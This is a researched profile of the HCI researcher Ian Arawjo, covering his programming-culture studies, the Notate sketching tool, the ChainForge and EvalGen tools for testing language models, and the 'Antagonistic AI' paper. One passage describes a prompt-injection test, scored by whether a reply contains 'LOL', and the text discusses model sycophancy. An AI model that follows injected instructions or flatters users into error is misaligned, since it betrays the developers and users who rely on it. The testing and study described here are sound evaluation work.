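# Ian Arawjo: career and research, from Cornell to Université de Montréal and Mila

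## Who is Ian Arawjo, and how did he come to Montréal?

Ian Arawjo researches human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computers. He is an assistant professor in the Department of Computer Science and Operations Research (DIRO, from its French name) at Université de Montréal and an associate academic member of Mila, an artificial intelligence research institute in Montréal. Most of his work is about programming as a human activity. Since 2023, he has also studied how people write and test instructions for AI models that produce text.

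Mila grew out of a university laboratory that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 1993. It now brings together machine-learning researchers from Université de Montréal, McGill University and other Quebec institutions, who keep their university jobs. Arawjo is an associate academic member, a looser affiliation than core membership. The university employs him, and Mila gives him a second research community. Mila's profile of him, *Ian Arawjo*, lists two doctoral students and a research intern.

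### The field and its conferences

Some HCI researchers interview people or watch them at work, as an anthropologist would. Others build software and study how people use it. Arawjo has done both. Mila credits him with ethnographic fieldwork, archival research, usability studies (in which a researcher watches people attempt tasks with a tool) and systems that thousands of people have used.

New software alone is rarely enough for an HCI paper. *ChainForge* (Arawjo, Swoopes and colleagues, 2024) lists as its contributions the program, two studies of people using it, and implications for the design of similar tools. The studies are often small. One recent paper from Arawjo's circle uses interviews with 18 researchers, and another uses sessions with ten video game players. Samples that small can reveal problems nobody had thought to ask about, but they give a poor estimate of how common those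 problems are.

In most sciences researchers publish in journals and use conferences to talk about work in progress. Computer science is different. Its leading conferences publish full peer-reviewed papers, and hiring committees give these roughly the weight that journal articles have elsewhere. Three conferences matter most for Arawjo's career:

- CHI, the Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems, covers the whole field. The University of Toronto Department of Computer Science (2024), in *U of T human-computer interaction research featured at CHI 2024*, called it the premier international conference in HCI.
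- CSCW, the conference on Computer-Supported Cooperative Work and Social Computing, is about how groups and communities use technology.
- UIST, the Symposium on User Interface Software and Technology, is the place for new kinds of interface and the engineering behind them.

All of these venues are hard to get into. Damien Masson, a colleague of Arawjo's at Université de Montréal, lists their acceptance rates alongside his own papers. CHI accepted 760 of 3,126 submissions in 2020 and 1,249 of 5,020 in 2025, so the rate stayed at about a quarter while submissions grew by 60%. UIST accepts a similar share but is far smaller, with 121 papers in 2023.

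These conferences also publish short pieces, such as demonstrations and posters, in separate volumes, so a CV entry that mentions one of them may not refer to a full paper. ChainForge, the software tool Arawjo is probably best known for, appeared at UIST in 2023 as a three-page piece of this kind and at CHI in 2024 as an 18-page paper.

### Concordia and Cornell

Arawjo's career began in Montréal too. He took a BA at Concordia University in Computation Arts, which combines programming with art and design. A short biography from the Topological Media Lab, one of the Concordia groups he worked for, describes him as a "dual programmer and designer" and lists five other labs and teams where he worked in a similar role. They include TAG, which works on games, and SpokenWeb, a project built around an archive of recorded poetry readings.

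His first release was *Kale In Dinoland*, an iPhone game that came out in 2012, while he was still a student. Apple featured it on the App Store. Its description on ModDB, a site about games, presents it as the return of an old favourite and a homage to the handheld games of the early 1990s. The Topological Media Lab calls it satirical, so the nostalgia may have been part of the satire.

The first research paper followed two years later. *PoetryLab* (Arawjo, Mitchell and Camlot, 2014) presented a "close listening game" for Apple's mobile devices at the first CHI PLAY, a conference on games and play, in Toronto that October. Around this time Arawjo was also working on an app for the Montreal Botanical Garden and on software for recognising sketches. In 2015 he and eight co-authors published a paper about composing for a garment that vibrates against the wearer's skin.

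The lab's biography ends by listing his personal interests as "sketch interpretation, tangible media, and games for education". Two of these appear in his Cornell research. His early papers there include work on games that teach programming, and his last big project was a system that reads hand-drawn notation inside computer code.

Arawjo must have moved to Cornell, in Ithaca, New York, in 2015 or 2016. He was still an undergraduate at the time of the Toronto conference in October 2014. His first papers with Cornell researchers, listed in his entry on dblp, a public bibliography of computer science, came out in early 2017. One is about TypeTalker, a system for leaving comments in a synthetic voice, and another is about teaching programming through a game. François Guimbretière, a Cornell specialist in interfaces, co-authored both.

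Tapan Parikh, who supervised Arawjo's doctorate, first appears as a co-author in 2019, by which time Arawjo had changed subject. For the dissertation, Arawjo studied programming as a social and cultural practice. The main publications from that work are a study of the Nairobi Play Project, a computing education programme in Kenya; "To Write Code", a history of programming notation that Arawjo wrote alone; and Notate, the system for drawn notation.

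The title of Arawjo's dissertation and the year of the degree are both uncertain. The degree probably came no earlier than the end of 2022, because ScienceBlog still called Arawjo a doctoral student in *Programming tool turns handwriting into computer code*, a report on Notate from about November of that year.

### Harvard and language models

He went from Cornell to Harvard for a postdoctoral post with Elena Glassman, a computer scientist who also specialises in HCI. He must have arrived by the first half of 2023, since ChainForge grew out of needs in the Harvard lab and was public by early that summer.

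ChainForge is a tool for testing large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text that produce text in response to an input, called a prompt. A prompt can be anything from a one-line question to pages of instructions with a document attached. ChatGPT is the best-known product that runs on an LLM.

Developers who put an LLM inside their software usually write a prompt template, which is a prompt with blanks in it, such as "Summarise this complaint in one sentence: {complaint}". The software fills the blank with each new customer's text.

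Finding a template that works for every complaint is harder than it looks. LLMs usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a good answer one day and a bad one the next. Small changes in wording can also alter the answers unexpectedly, so one good reply is very little evidence that a template works.

Suppose a developer wants to compare two templates on ten complaints, using four models, and asks for three replies each time to allow for randomness. That makes 2 × 10 × 4 × 3 = 240 replies to read. LLM evaluation means collecting such replies and judging them against some standard. Arawjo and colleagues point out that auditors checking a model for bias face much the same task, and that many people who attempt it have no background in machine learning.

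A patient person could grade 240 replies by hand, but evaluations commonly run to hundreds or thousands of queries, according to *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), a paper Arawjo wrote with four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. At that scale, people use assertions, which are automatic pass-or-fail checks on an output. Some assertions are a few lines of code, such as a check that a summary has fewer than thirty words. Code is not much use for judging whether a summary is concise or polite, so developers increasingly use an LLM for that. Researchers call this LLM-assisted evaluation, a term that also covers having an LLM write the checks.

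The grader may have the same weaknesses as the model it grades. Shankar and colleagues recall that MIT researchers posted a paper claiming that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could ace the university's exams in electrical engineering and computer science. Critics discredited the claim within hours, and one of their main objections was that the researchers had relied on GPT-4 to mark its own answers. Other experiments have found that an LLM choosing the best of several responses can favour one because of its place in the list.

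### Back to Montréal

By February 2024 Arawjo had moved again, this time to Montréal, where he had studied. *Antagonistic AI* (Cai, Arawjo and Glassman, 2024), which came out that month, lists him at Université de Montréal and the other two authors at Harvard. The April paper with the Berkeley researchers also lists him at Université de Montréal. The CHI version of the ChainForge paper, published in May, still lists him at Harvard, presumably because he had done the work there.

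Arawjo's professorship is usually dated to January 2024. That fits these addresses, but the source is ScholarLink's *Dr. Ian Arawjo*, a profile on a commercial site for graduate school applicants. The profile is careless, since it lists a master's degree in pharmacology as a requirement for studying with Arawjo, a computer scientist. January 2024 is therefore likely but unconfirmed. Either way, his time at Harvard was short, because no more than about fifteen months separate the last description of him as a doctoral student from the first paper with a Montréal address.

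Masson joined the same department's faculty in October 2024, also with an affiliation to Mila, and co-leads the Montréal HCI group.

| Period | Main collaborators | Joint work |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell, to 2022 | Tapan Parikh, Ariam Mogos, François Guimbretière, Steven Jackson, Kentaro Toyama | TypeTalker; "Teaching Programming with Gamified Semantics"; the Nairobi Play Project study; Notate |
| Harvard, 2023 to early 2024 | Elena Glassman, Priyan Vaithilingam, Chelse Swoopes, Martin Wattenberg, Alice Cai | ChainForge; "Antagonistic AI"; "Imagining a Future of Designing with AI" |
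| Berkeley, 2024 (a collaboration, not a post) | Shreya Shankar, J.D. Zamfirescu-Pereira, Björn Hartmann, Aditya Parameswaran | "Who Validates the Validators?" |
| Montréal, from 2024 | Jingyue Zhang, Damien Masson, Karla Felix Navarro, Eugene Syriani, Jinghui Cheng | ChainBuddy; "How Notations Evolve"; "Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI"; StarCharM |

Some of these collaborations span several rows of the table. Glassman and Vaithilingam kept publishing with Arawjo after he left Harvard, most prominently on Semantic Commit, a system the three presented with four other co-authors at UIST in 2025. "How Notations Evolve", a 2026 CHI paper, has Glassman from Harvard, Zamfirescu-Pereira from the Berkeley project, and Zhang and Masson from Montréal among its authors, according to *Ian Arawjo* on rankdblp, a site that ranks the publications in dblp.

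Arawjo is listed last on that paper. HCI papers usually list the senior researcher last, and he has usually been in that position since moving to Montréal. His first-author papers, which are the ones that won him prizes, almost all date from his years at Cornell and Harvard.

### Awards

Mila says that papers with Arawjo as first author have won awards at CHI, CSCW and UIST, but does not name the papers. The UIST award went to the Notate paper, which received an honorable mention, the rank below best paper, in 2022, as ScienceBlog reported at the time. It is Arawjo's only full-length UIST paper as first author.

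For the other two conferences, dblp only narrows down the possible papers. He was first author of two full papers at CSCW, one on TypeTalker and one on the Nairobi Play Project. The three candidates at CHI are the 2017 paper on teaching programming through a game, "To Write Code" from 2020, and the ChainForge paper from 2024.

ScholarLink lists three best paper awards for him, again without titles. If one of them is his UIST honorable mention, ScholarLink has mislabeled it, which is a good reason not to rely on the site for the other two.

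## What did the doctoral work say about programming and culture?

At Cornell, Arawjo treated programming as a social and cultural practice as well as a technical one. People program with inherited habits and equipment, often alongside others they may or may not get on with, and little of this is visible in the finished code. Arawjo's biography on the website of the School of Intercultural Computing, a project he shares with the educator Ariam Mogos, places his work "at the intersection of programming, culture, and history". He pursued this idea in classes for young refugees in Kenya, then by studying the early history of computing, and finally by building a tool that lets programmers draw part of a program.

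### Sharing laptops in a refugee camp

The Nairobi Play Project teaches young people from groups in conflict, or at risk of it, to make video games together. UNAOC, a United Nations body that promotes dialogue between cultures, supported workshops in Nairobi for young Kenyans and for refugees from Eritrea and Ethiopia. The model later spread to Kakuma, a refugee camp in Kenya, according to the School of Intercultural Computing's *Intercultural Play Project*. Children work in mixed groups and program in Scratch by snapping coloured blocks together on a screen.

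Arawjo studied the project with Mogos, who was a member of it, Steven Jackson and Tapan Parikh of Cornell, and Kentaro Toyama of the University of Michigan. Their paper, "Computing Education for Intercultural Learning", won an honorable mention at CSCW in 2019, which is almost certainly the CSCW award that Mila mentions without naming the paper. Lefkowitz (2019) described the work for Cornell in *Computer science classes break down cultural barriers, study shows*. Teachers who were refugees themselves led 30 after-school sessions, which UNICEF's Kenya programme funded. The researchers observed classes, interviewed teachers and students, and ran surveys before and after the programme.

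Much of the cooperation seems to have come from a shortage of laptops, which meant students had to sit together and talk. One boy said the teacher deliberately mixed Congolese and Sudanese students, and that they had to communicate "because there is only one computer". A Somali girl at first resisted working with a South Sudanese boy, but she shared a laptop with him for a month and came to call him her best friend.

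The subject also helped. Many students thought they would not have had permission to join any other kind of class, and one girl said her mother approved because nobody else in the family had ever used a computer. The tools were unfamiliar, and fixing broken programs made people laugh. Arawjo also suggests that programmers have to consider a problem from the computer's perspective, which resembles seeing things from another person's point of view. This explanation is the most speculative, because a computer has no history or grievances, and predicting how it will follow an instruction is very different from understanding a neighbour.

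Making a game together also forced students to settle disagreements. In one group, a Burundian boy, a Somali boy and two Dinka girls from South Sudan designed a game about malaria. The girls wanted players to look for indigenous plant medicine. The Somali boy called that old-fashioned and argued for pills. The others eventually agreed with him, and in the finished game characters dodge mosquitoes to reach little red pills.

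Arawjo regards friction like this as a source of learning, but the episode could also be seen as one confident boy overruling two girls about their own tradition. The researchers recognized this danger and found that classes could reproduce existing power hierarchies if teachers did not notice and step in.

Some conflicts were much more serious. Two Dinka students stopped coming when they learned that their teacher was Nuer, because the two groups were fighting at the time. The teacher visited them and persuaded them to come back, and they finished the programme. An ethnically mixed team of boys made a game in which migrants reclaim their land by killing all the men of another tribe, and the teachers encouraged them to find a different solution. The boys had cooperated with teammates from another ethnic group while making this game, so cooperation within a team is a poor measure of tolerance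 in general.

Fieldwork like this is good for learning how something happens. The researchers could follow a friendship from a seating arrangement, through a month of sharing, to the girl's own description of it, but they could not establish that programming was responsible. A drama club that mixed its members and made them share equipment might have done as well, and Lefkowitz mentions no comparison group. The surveys could show a change over the programme, but other things happened to the students in those months. Mogos's part in the project gave the team inside knowledge but also a stake in a good result. The University of Michigan's title, *Computer science classes may have positive social effects* (2019), is closer to the evidence than Cornell's headline about breaking down barriers.

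If the friendships formed largely because laptops were scarce, a school that gives every child a laptop should not expect the same result. The approach may also depend on the local conflict. In 2019 the team began adapting the activities for American schools, where tensions often run along racial lines, and tried a few in early 2020 before the pandemic interrupted the work, according to the School of Intercultural Computing's *Decoding Racecraft*. Arawjo and Mogos then published a journal article, *Intercultural Computing Education* (2021).

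### How programs came to be typed

"To Write Code" (2020) examines how typing became the normal way to program. Almost all professional programmers type, but there are other ways to program, such as dragging blocks with a mouse, as children do in Scratch. Arawjo argues that typing was one of several possible outcomes, and that the typewriter strongly influenced this one.

In the 1940s, people who wanted to describe a computation for a machine had no established notation, so they borrowed from written and drawn practices they already knew. *How Notations Evolve* (Zhang, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2026), which Arawjo co-authored, later found similar borrowing in fields such as music and chemistry.

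Flow diagrams are an example from computing. Knuth and Trabb Pardo, in *The Early Development of Programming Languages*, date those of Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann to 1946. According to the blog post *Early high level programming languages*, some boxes held operations, such as storing a value in memory, and others marked a choice, with one exit for plus and one for minus. Early programmers considered such diagrams an essential part of programming, according to *Typewritten Code* (2022), an essay that draws on Arawjo's paper.

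FORTRAN, which John Backus and colleagues at IBM developed between 1954 and 1957, borrowed from algebra instead. Its name is short for "formula translation".

The keyboard then narrowed the choice, because programmers entered their programs on machines descended from the typewriter, which had keys for letters, digits and a small number of symbols. They couldn't type a flow diagram. Algebra fitted better, but some of its notation had to change. A FORTRAN programmer wrote x² as X**2, and many later languages use <= for ≤ and -> for an arrow. Arawjo calls programs made only of such characters "typewritten code". In his account, FORTRAN came out of "incremental improvements" to the way its designers already worked with computers, using the keyboards they had, and was not inevitable.

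After that, manufacturers had little reason to add keys, since the popular languages needed only the characters on existing keyboards, and the next language designers made do with the same set. Kenneth Iverson, who created APL, complained in 1980 of an "unfortunate circularity" between the design of languages and the design of machines. After a few decades, typed text no longer seemed like a choice, and programmers came to treat drawing as something they did on a whiteboard before the real work began. In *Code Shaping*, Yen, Zhao and Vogel (2025) cite Arawjo's history when they blame this view for the gap between sketching and coding, which makes programmers switch back and forth and risk losing ideas.

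The history makes a good case that typed code depended on circumstances. It explains less well why typing has lasted, since the mouse and the tablet removed the typewriter's limits long ago. *Typewritten Code* says typing persists because old programs need maintenance, new ones rely on existing libraries, and the standard tools for editing code and tracking changes are built for text. But text is also easy to search, copy and compare line by line, and these would be advantages even if programmers were starting afresh.

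APL fits neither explanation neatly. It uses its own mathematical symbols, and keyboards exist for typing them, so the technical barrier was never absolute, but only 0.65% of respondents to a large 2021 survey of developers used it. That could be because programmers are locked into typewritten code or because most of them prefer ordinary characters, and Arawjo's history doesn't establish which.

He also concludes more broadly that writing code always involves what he calls translation work. A programmer has to express a practice that has its own conventions in a notation with different ones. A payroll clerk's understanding of overtime has to become a set of exact conditions, and a physicist's diagram has to become a list of typed commands. A reader called j, who recommended the paper in the Future of Coding online community, described this as "mapping one culture to another".

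Like translators, the students in the refugee camp had to decide what to keep when they made their game about malaria. The game needed a rule for what makes a sick person better, and their families might have given different answers. An outsider who read only the finished program would see that touching a pill counts as success, but would not see the argument about plant medicine.

Arawjo's practical proposal was what he calls heterogeneous programming, in which a single program can mix several notations and the programmer uses whichever suits each part. In his example, a diagram of a quantum circuit would sit among lines of typed code and run as part of the program, whereas today it would be at most an illustration in the documentation. He had a working version of this two years later.

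### Notate and the drawn circuit

Notate adds drawing to Jupyter, a widely used computational notebook. A notebook is a document made up of cells, short pieces of code that the user can run separately, with each result shown below its cell. Arawjo developed Notate with Anthony DeArmas, Michael Roberts, Shrutarshi Basu and Parikh, and they called the general approach notational programming.

They tested it on quantum circuits, which specialists already draw as diagrams. Each qubit, the basic unit of information in a quantum computer, has a horizontal line called a wire. Symbols on the wires stand for operations called gates, and the reader follows them from left to right. To run the circuit, a programmer normally retypes it as code using a software library such as IBM's Qiskit, where a command like qc.h(0) puts a gate called H on the first wire. It is harder to see which gate acts on which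 wire in the code than in the drawing, because the reader has to work it out from the numbers.

With Notate, the programmer opens a small canvas inside a line of code and draws the circuit with a pen. A recogniser named qcr, which combines older sketch-recognition techniques with a deep-learning model, converts the drawing into Qiskit code. Notate also links handwritten names to typed ones, so an "n" in the diagram refers to the variable n in the code. Typed code can refer to things in the drawing too. Values from the rest of the program can feed into the drawing, so it isn't limited to one fixed circuit.

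The full system took Arawjo about a year to build, including training and retraining the model, according to Halfacree's *Notate Lets Programmers Define Quantum Circuits by Simply Drawing a Diagram*. In the user study, the team gave 12 people aged 18 to 27 a tablet with Notate and six tasks of increasing complexity. All 12 completed the first five tasks, and nine finished the last one before time ran out. The researchers compared their times with those of people who solved equivalent tasks by typing Qiskit code.

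The most striking result came from the third task, in which the Notate participants were significantly faster than the Qiskit participants. The task introduced a mark called the slash-wire, which the Notate participants had never seen before, while the Qiskit participants could use a for loop, the ordinary way to repeat an instruction in typed code, which they already knew. People using Notate also usually lost some time to recognition errors.

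The result is encouraging but narrow. Quantum circuits are a favourable case because they began as drawings. The third task also tested the slash-wire as much as the pen, and a typed language with an equally compact way to repeat gates might have done just as well. According to the paper, which notation is better depends on the task, the notation's design and the person using it. Arawjo made broader claims in public, saying that the current infrastructure of programming "is actually holding us back" and that people were ready for features like this. He gave sketched charts in data science as another possible use. A study of twelve young people drawing circuits on tablets cannot establish these broader claims.

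Hackaday's *Better Coding Through Sketching* used an example from chip design to question how well drawing works for large designs. Engineers new to FPGAs, chips that can be configured after manufacture, often want to draw the circuit they have in mind. Even the small circuit that lights up the segments of a digital number display is hard to draw and correct, but it takes only a few readable lines in VHDL or Verilog, two typed languages for describing hardware. Drawing a whole processor is possible but far more work. One commenter dismissed flowcharts as "crutches for the incompetent". Such remarks lend some support to Arawjo's view that notation is partly a matter of culture, since the commenter is judging the people who draw as well as the drawings.

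The Notate paper responds that programmers don't have to draw everything. It calls for designs that "mix modalities, instead of demanding one for all time", so a programmer could draw a small circuit and type the code that repeats or combines it. The slash-wire also lets a short drawing replace a loop. These features handle large programs fairly well if the programs divide into parts small enough to draw. Correcting mistakes is a harder problem. A mistyped number can be replaced with a keystroke or two, but someone who leaves out a gate may have to redraw its neighbours to make room, and then hope that the recogniser reads the new version properly. The study used six short tasks, so it provides little evidence about maintaining a drawn program over months.

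Later researchers still use pen input, but often for a different purpose. Yen and colleagues criticize Notate for leaving the connection between sketch and code implicit. That is a little harsh, since names link the two, but a drawing in Notate does stay inside its own canvas. In Yen and colleagues' system, the programmer draws directly over the code, for instance an arrow from some data to a rough bar chart, and an AI model then edits the code to match. The programmer uses the drawing to request a change, and the program itself remains typed.

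They tested the system with 18 programmers over three rounds. In the first round, some participants went back to the keyboard for small corrections because the model usually took four to eight seconds to respond. This supports part of Hackaday's objection, although a faster model would weaken that objection. *Sketch Bug* (2026) extends pen input to debugging, letting programmers use sketches to control where a running program pauses.

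Recognition took up much of the work on Notate, and it has changed more than anything else since. *Quantum Circuit Vision* (2026) tests how well AI models turn images of circuit diagrams into code for Amazon's quantum software. The simpler of its two methods gives the model only the image and a few sentences of instructions.

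## How did the Harvard work turn to testing language models?

Notate let programmers draw one part of a program with a pen. ChainForge, which Arawjo built during the Harvard post, lets people lay out a whole experiment on LLMs as a diagram of boxes and lines. The programmer Simon Willison tried it in November 2024 and wrote on his blog that it reminded him of Yahoo Pipes, an old website where people combined web feeds by connecting boxes.

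Chat windows are poorly suited to such experiments because they show one reply at a time. In 2023, the alternatives mostly required programming or worked only for narrow tasks. Arawjo and colleagues designed ChainForge for choosing models and prompt templates, and for testing hypotheses about how models behave, such as whether a model gives men and women different career advice.

### A run through ChainForge

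Suppose a museum wants an LLM to write short labels for the objects in its collection. In ChainForge, a curator adds a box, called a node, that holds descriptions of five objects. A second node holds three prompt templates, each with a blank for the description. The curator draws a line between the nodes, and ChainForge puts every description into every template, which makes 3 × 5 = 15 prompts. The curator then selects four models and asks for three responses to each prompt, which produces 15 × 4 × 3 = 180 labels.

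The next node is an evaluator, which here could be a line of code that passes any label of fifty words or fewer. A final node charts the results, which the curator can group by template (60 labels each) or by model (45 each).

If two of the templates pass more than 50 times out of 60 and the third passes only 30 times, the curator might drop the third. But a breakdown by model could show that three models each passed 10 times out of 15 with that template and the fourth never did, in which case many of the failures come from using it with that one model. The chart also covers only five objects, and asking for ten responses instead of three would produce 600 labels without adding any objects.

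A screenshot in Willison's post shows a real test of prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in text that a model has to process, hoping the model will follow it instead of the developer's prompt. One side of the screen lists ordinary commands and attempted injections. The evaluator checks each reply for "LOL", which indicates that an injection worked, and a bar chart compares the success rates for PaLM 2, Claude, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Newer models have long since replaced these, so the ranking is only of historical interest, but a user can repeat the test on current models by changing the selection in one node.

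### How people used it

The team released ChainForge early and revised it with help from academics and online users. They then observed people using it in a lab and interviewed others. People from a range of backgrounds managed to test hypotheses that mattered to them, some of them in real projects. Arawjo and colleagues describe three modes of work:

- In opportunistic exploration, people try out prompts, inputs and models quickly to see what happens.
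- In limited evaluation, they set up a small automatic check, which the researchers call "prototyping an evaluation".
- In iterative refinement, they already have a prompt and a way to score it, and they adjust both.

People found it difficult to move from a small check to a large one. After setting up an automatic evaluation, even developers and machine-learning academics seemed to generalize from a handful of outputs. People also compared models using unstated standards, and one person's standards could contradict another's. The curator would still have to decide what a good label is, even with better software to produce the 180 labels.

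ChainForge remains free to use and modify. Its page on the code-hosting site GitHub has about 3,000 stars, which are roughly bookmarks, according to the software agency DEV.co. As of June 2026, the latest release was v0.3.6, from May 2025. According to its release notes, that version accepts images as inputs for models from four providers and can pass an image generated by one model to another. DEV.co's warning that ChainForge evaluates only text therefore looks out of date.

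ChainForge connects to several companies' services, so it needs regular repair. Willison got OpenAI's models to work in it in 2024, but Anthropic's returned errors. More than a year without a release is therefore a reason for some caution. Arawjo's Montréal group has since built another system, ChainBuddy, on top of ChainForge.

### Checking the automatic graders

The museum could easily trust a word count, but if it also wanted friendly labels, it would probably ask an LLM to judge them. The prompt-testing tools of the time gave users little help in checking whether the LLM's judgments matched their own. Shankar and colleagues addressed this with EvalGen, an extension to ChainForge that compares possible assertions with a sample of the user's own grades and keeps the ones that agree best.

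EvalGen starts with the user's prompt. GPT-4 proposes criteria in plain language, such as a length limit or a positive tone, and the user can edit or delete them or add others. The user also chooses whether code or an LLM should check each criterion. GPT-4 then writes several candidate assertions per criterion, because any one of them may be faulty. EvalGen runs each candidate on the outputs as soon as it is ready and discards any that crash.

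Meanwhile, the user gives outputs a thumbs up or a thumbs down. EvalGen alternates between showing outputs that look suspicious and outputs that do not, to try to collect both kinds of grade. An output looks suspicious if it fails assertions that most other outputs pass. When the user stops grading, EvalGen selects the best candidate for each criterion and shows a report card.

Two numbers measure agreement with the user. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that the assertions catch. The false failure rate (FFR) is the share of good outputs that they wrongly reject. An output fails if any assertion in the set fails it, so the definitions are:

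Coverage = bad outputs that fail at least one assertion ÷ all bad outputs

FFR = good outputs that fail at least one assertion ÷ all good outputs

Alignment = 2 × Coverage × (1 − FFR) ÷ (Coverage + (1 − FFR))

Alignment is a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either part is low. Assertions that reject everything have perfect coverage, but their FFR is 1 and their alignment is 0.

Say the curator grades 20 labels and finds 8 bad and 12 good. One assertion rejects 6 of the bad labels and 3 of the good ones. Coverage is 6/8 = 0.75, FFR is 3/12 = 0.25, and alignment is 0.75. A second assertion catches one more bad label but rejects three more good ones. Coverage rises to 0.875, FFR rises to 0.5, and alignment falls to about 0.64. Adding an assertion can never lower coverage or FFR, so a longer list of checks may well be worse.

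Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen on two tasks with SPADE, an earlier system that chooses criteria without human input. In the first task, GPT-3.5 extracted information from 84 doctor-patient conversations without revealing personal details. In the second, it wrote descriptions of 100 Amazon products. Two of the researchers graded all the outputs by hand.

| | Medical: EvalGen | Medical: SPADE | Products: EvalGen | Products: SPADE |
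|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertions | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| False failure rate | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |
| Alignment | 48% | 48% | 66% | 54% |

EvalGen did as well as SPADE or better with fewer assertions, and it needed only 16 graded outputs per task, while SPADE had all the graded outputs. Some of SPADE's extra assertions checked things nobody had asked for, such as a neutral tone in the medical summaries. Others were naive, such as code that searched the product descriptions for phrases like "never order". EvalGen instead had an LLM check that the description was positive throughout.

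The comparison is somewhat biased towards EvalGen, because the researchers chose its criteria themselves and did the grading. EvalGen also made many errors. On the medical task, both systems missed 18 of the 27 bad outputs. On the product task, EvalGen's assertions rejected about 20 of the 51 good descriptions. A company could use such checks to flag outputs for review, but it would be unwise to rely on them alone to filter what customers see.

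### Criteria drift

The team then watched nine practitioners use EvalGen. All had built LLM software for a company or product and had answered a Twitter post about the problem of validating the validators. GPT-3.5 had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, and the practitioners' task was to check its outputs. They had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

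Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by the suggested criteria, and one said they relieved "writer's block". The participants were far more divided on whether the assertions matched their grades. On a scale from 1 to 7, four gave a 5 or 6, one gave a 4, and four gave a 3 or lower.

The main reason was that many participants were unsure of their own standards. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria while grading. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes criteria drift. Participants sometimes wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and sometimes reinterpreted an existing one. Two people began with the rule that everything the model extracted must be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they decided it was enough if most of the items were.

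Hashtags caused a subtler problem. The prompt included an instruction not to extract them, and every participant had a criterion about this. For a tweet containing #Nike, one participant wanted no mention of Nike at all, while another accepted "Nike" without the # sign. EvalGen generated the same code for both, which checked for the # character and suited only the second participant. The first could state the rule properly only after grading several outputs. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said another participant, who was struggling with the same question.

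This is why nobody can write the whole grading standard in advance. A criterion that looks complete still leaves some cases undecided, and its writer doesn't know which of them the model will produce. The cases also change with the prompt and the model. A more capable grader doesn't solve this, because the user hasn't yet decided how those cases should be graded. Teachers have a similar experience when they revise a marking scheme halfway through a pile of exams.

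Shankar and colleagues doubt that graders' criteria would settle even with more time. They compare graders to judges in court, who keep meeting cases that lawmakers did not foresee. The study gives good evidence that criteria change during the first 40 minutes, but it was too short to show whether they keep changing.

Some of the drift may also have come from participants lowering their standards. Those who relaxed "all proper nouns" to "most" may have understood their needs better, or they may have settled for what GPT-3.5 could do. The researchers describe people reinterpreting criteria to fit the model's behaviour. An evaluation that adapts like this could end up approving whatever the model does. Keeping the old grades and recording why a criterion changed would at least make this visible.

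Later work has focused on the AI grader. *PromptOps* (November 2026) describes a related problem called judge drift, in which a fixed AI grader's judgments gradually diverge from the policy people intended because the cases or the policy have changed. For example, a grader that worked well on labels for paintings might do badly when the museum starts labeling medieval weapons.

Revising a criterion may not be enough to change the grades, either. In an experiment in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed the meaning of the grading criteria for 1,000 health conversations and left the responses unchanged. A grader that followed the criteria should have reversed every verdict, but the model Gemma did so in only 16.8% of the pairs and LLaMA in 32.2%. A small AI model wrote the reversed criteria, and a few may have been faulty despite a manual check, but that is unlikely to explain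 such a large gap. Anyone who rewrites a criterion in a tool like EvalGen therefore needs to test it against human grades again.

Other researchers have more confidence in well-written criteria. *CDRRM* (2026) recommends explicit rubrics to correct bias and inconsistency in AI graders. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) provides some support for this. More detailed instructions tended to make graders more consistent, although no model was acceptably consistent on every criterion.

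These results are compatible with criteria drift, because a grader can apply a detailed rubric consistently and still miss what the user cares about. Having several AI graders agree doesn't help much. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that they can agree while moving away from human judgement, so someone still has to compare their grades with people's or with the facts of the task. It is probably sensible to read a batch of outputs before writing the detailed rubric, and to expect to revise it. None of these experiments had people grade for the days or weeks needed to find out whether their criteria ever settle.

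### The case for disagreeable AI

EvalGen treats an output as good if the user approves of it. "Antagonistic AI", by Alice Cai, Arawjo and Glassman, questions whether approval is always the right target. Cai and Arawjo contributed equally to the paper, which they call a provocation.

Cai and colleagues object to sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to flatter users and agree with them. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of responses, which reflect how a response feels at the time. This rewards comforting responses, even when criticism would be more useful in the long run. The LLMs of early 2024 often went along with factual errors and avoided strong positions. Cai and colleagues also object to the assumption that one polite manner, which they associate with American and European customer service, is good for everyone.

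They propose exploring AI that deliberately opposes its users. It might play against them in a game, attack their ideas, or criticise them personally. People already seek this out from sparring partners and strict coaches, and the researchers think AI versions could build resilience, improve ideas or entertain.

The researchers first experimented on themselves. One system, Debbie Downer, harshly criticised every idea it was given, and one researcher found it so useful for brainstorming that they kept using it. Another described a personal difficulty to an antagonistic model, which replied, more or less, that they had better things to do. The researcher put down the phone and did something else. Ordinary GPT-4 had responded with sympathetic words and a list of suggestions, which prolonged the conversation without making them feel better. But some of the experiments were ugly, as when Llama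 2 told one researcher that quitting smoking was a stupid idea.

The team then held a two-hour workshop in which 17 people in five groups designed imaginary products. One group proposed a Coming-Out Assistant, which would let young LGBTQ+ people rehearse a difficult conversation with a hostile character.

From this work Cai and colleagues derive three conditions for responsible design. The first is consent. Users must opt in after a thorough briefing and be able to stop at any time, and agreeing to harsh criticism of their ideas does not mean agreeing to attacks on their identity. The second is context, since a remark that helps a person one day may hurt them the next. The third is framing the hostility with a clear purpose or a story, such as a role-play, so users can keep some distance from it. The researchers also advise designers to try their own systems first and to consider a debriefing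 afterwards.

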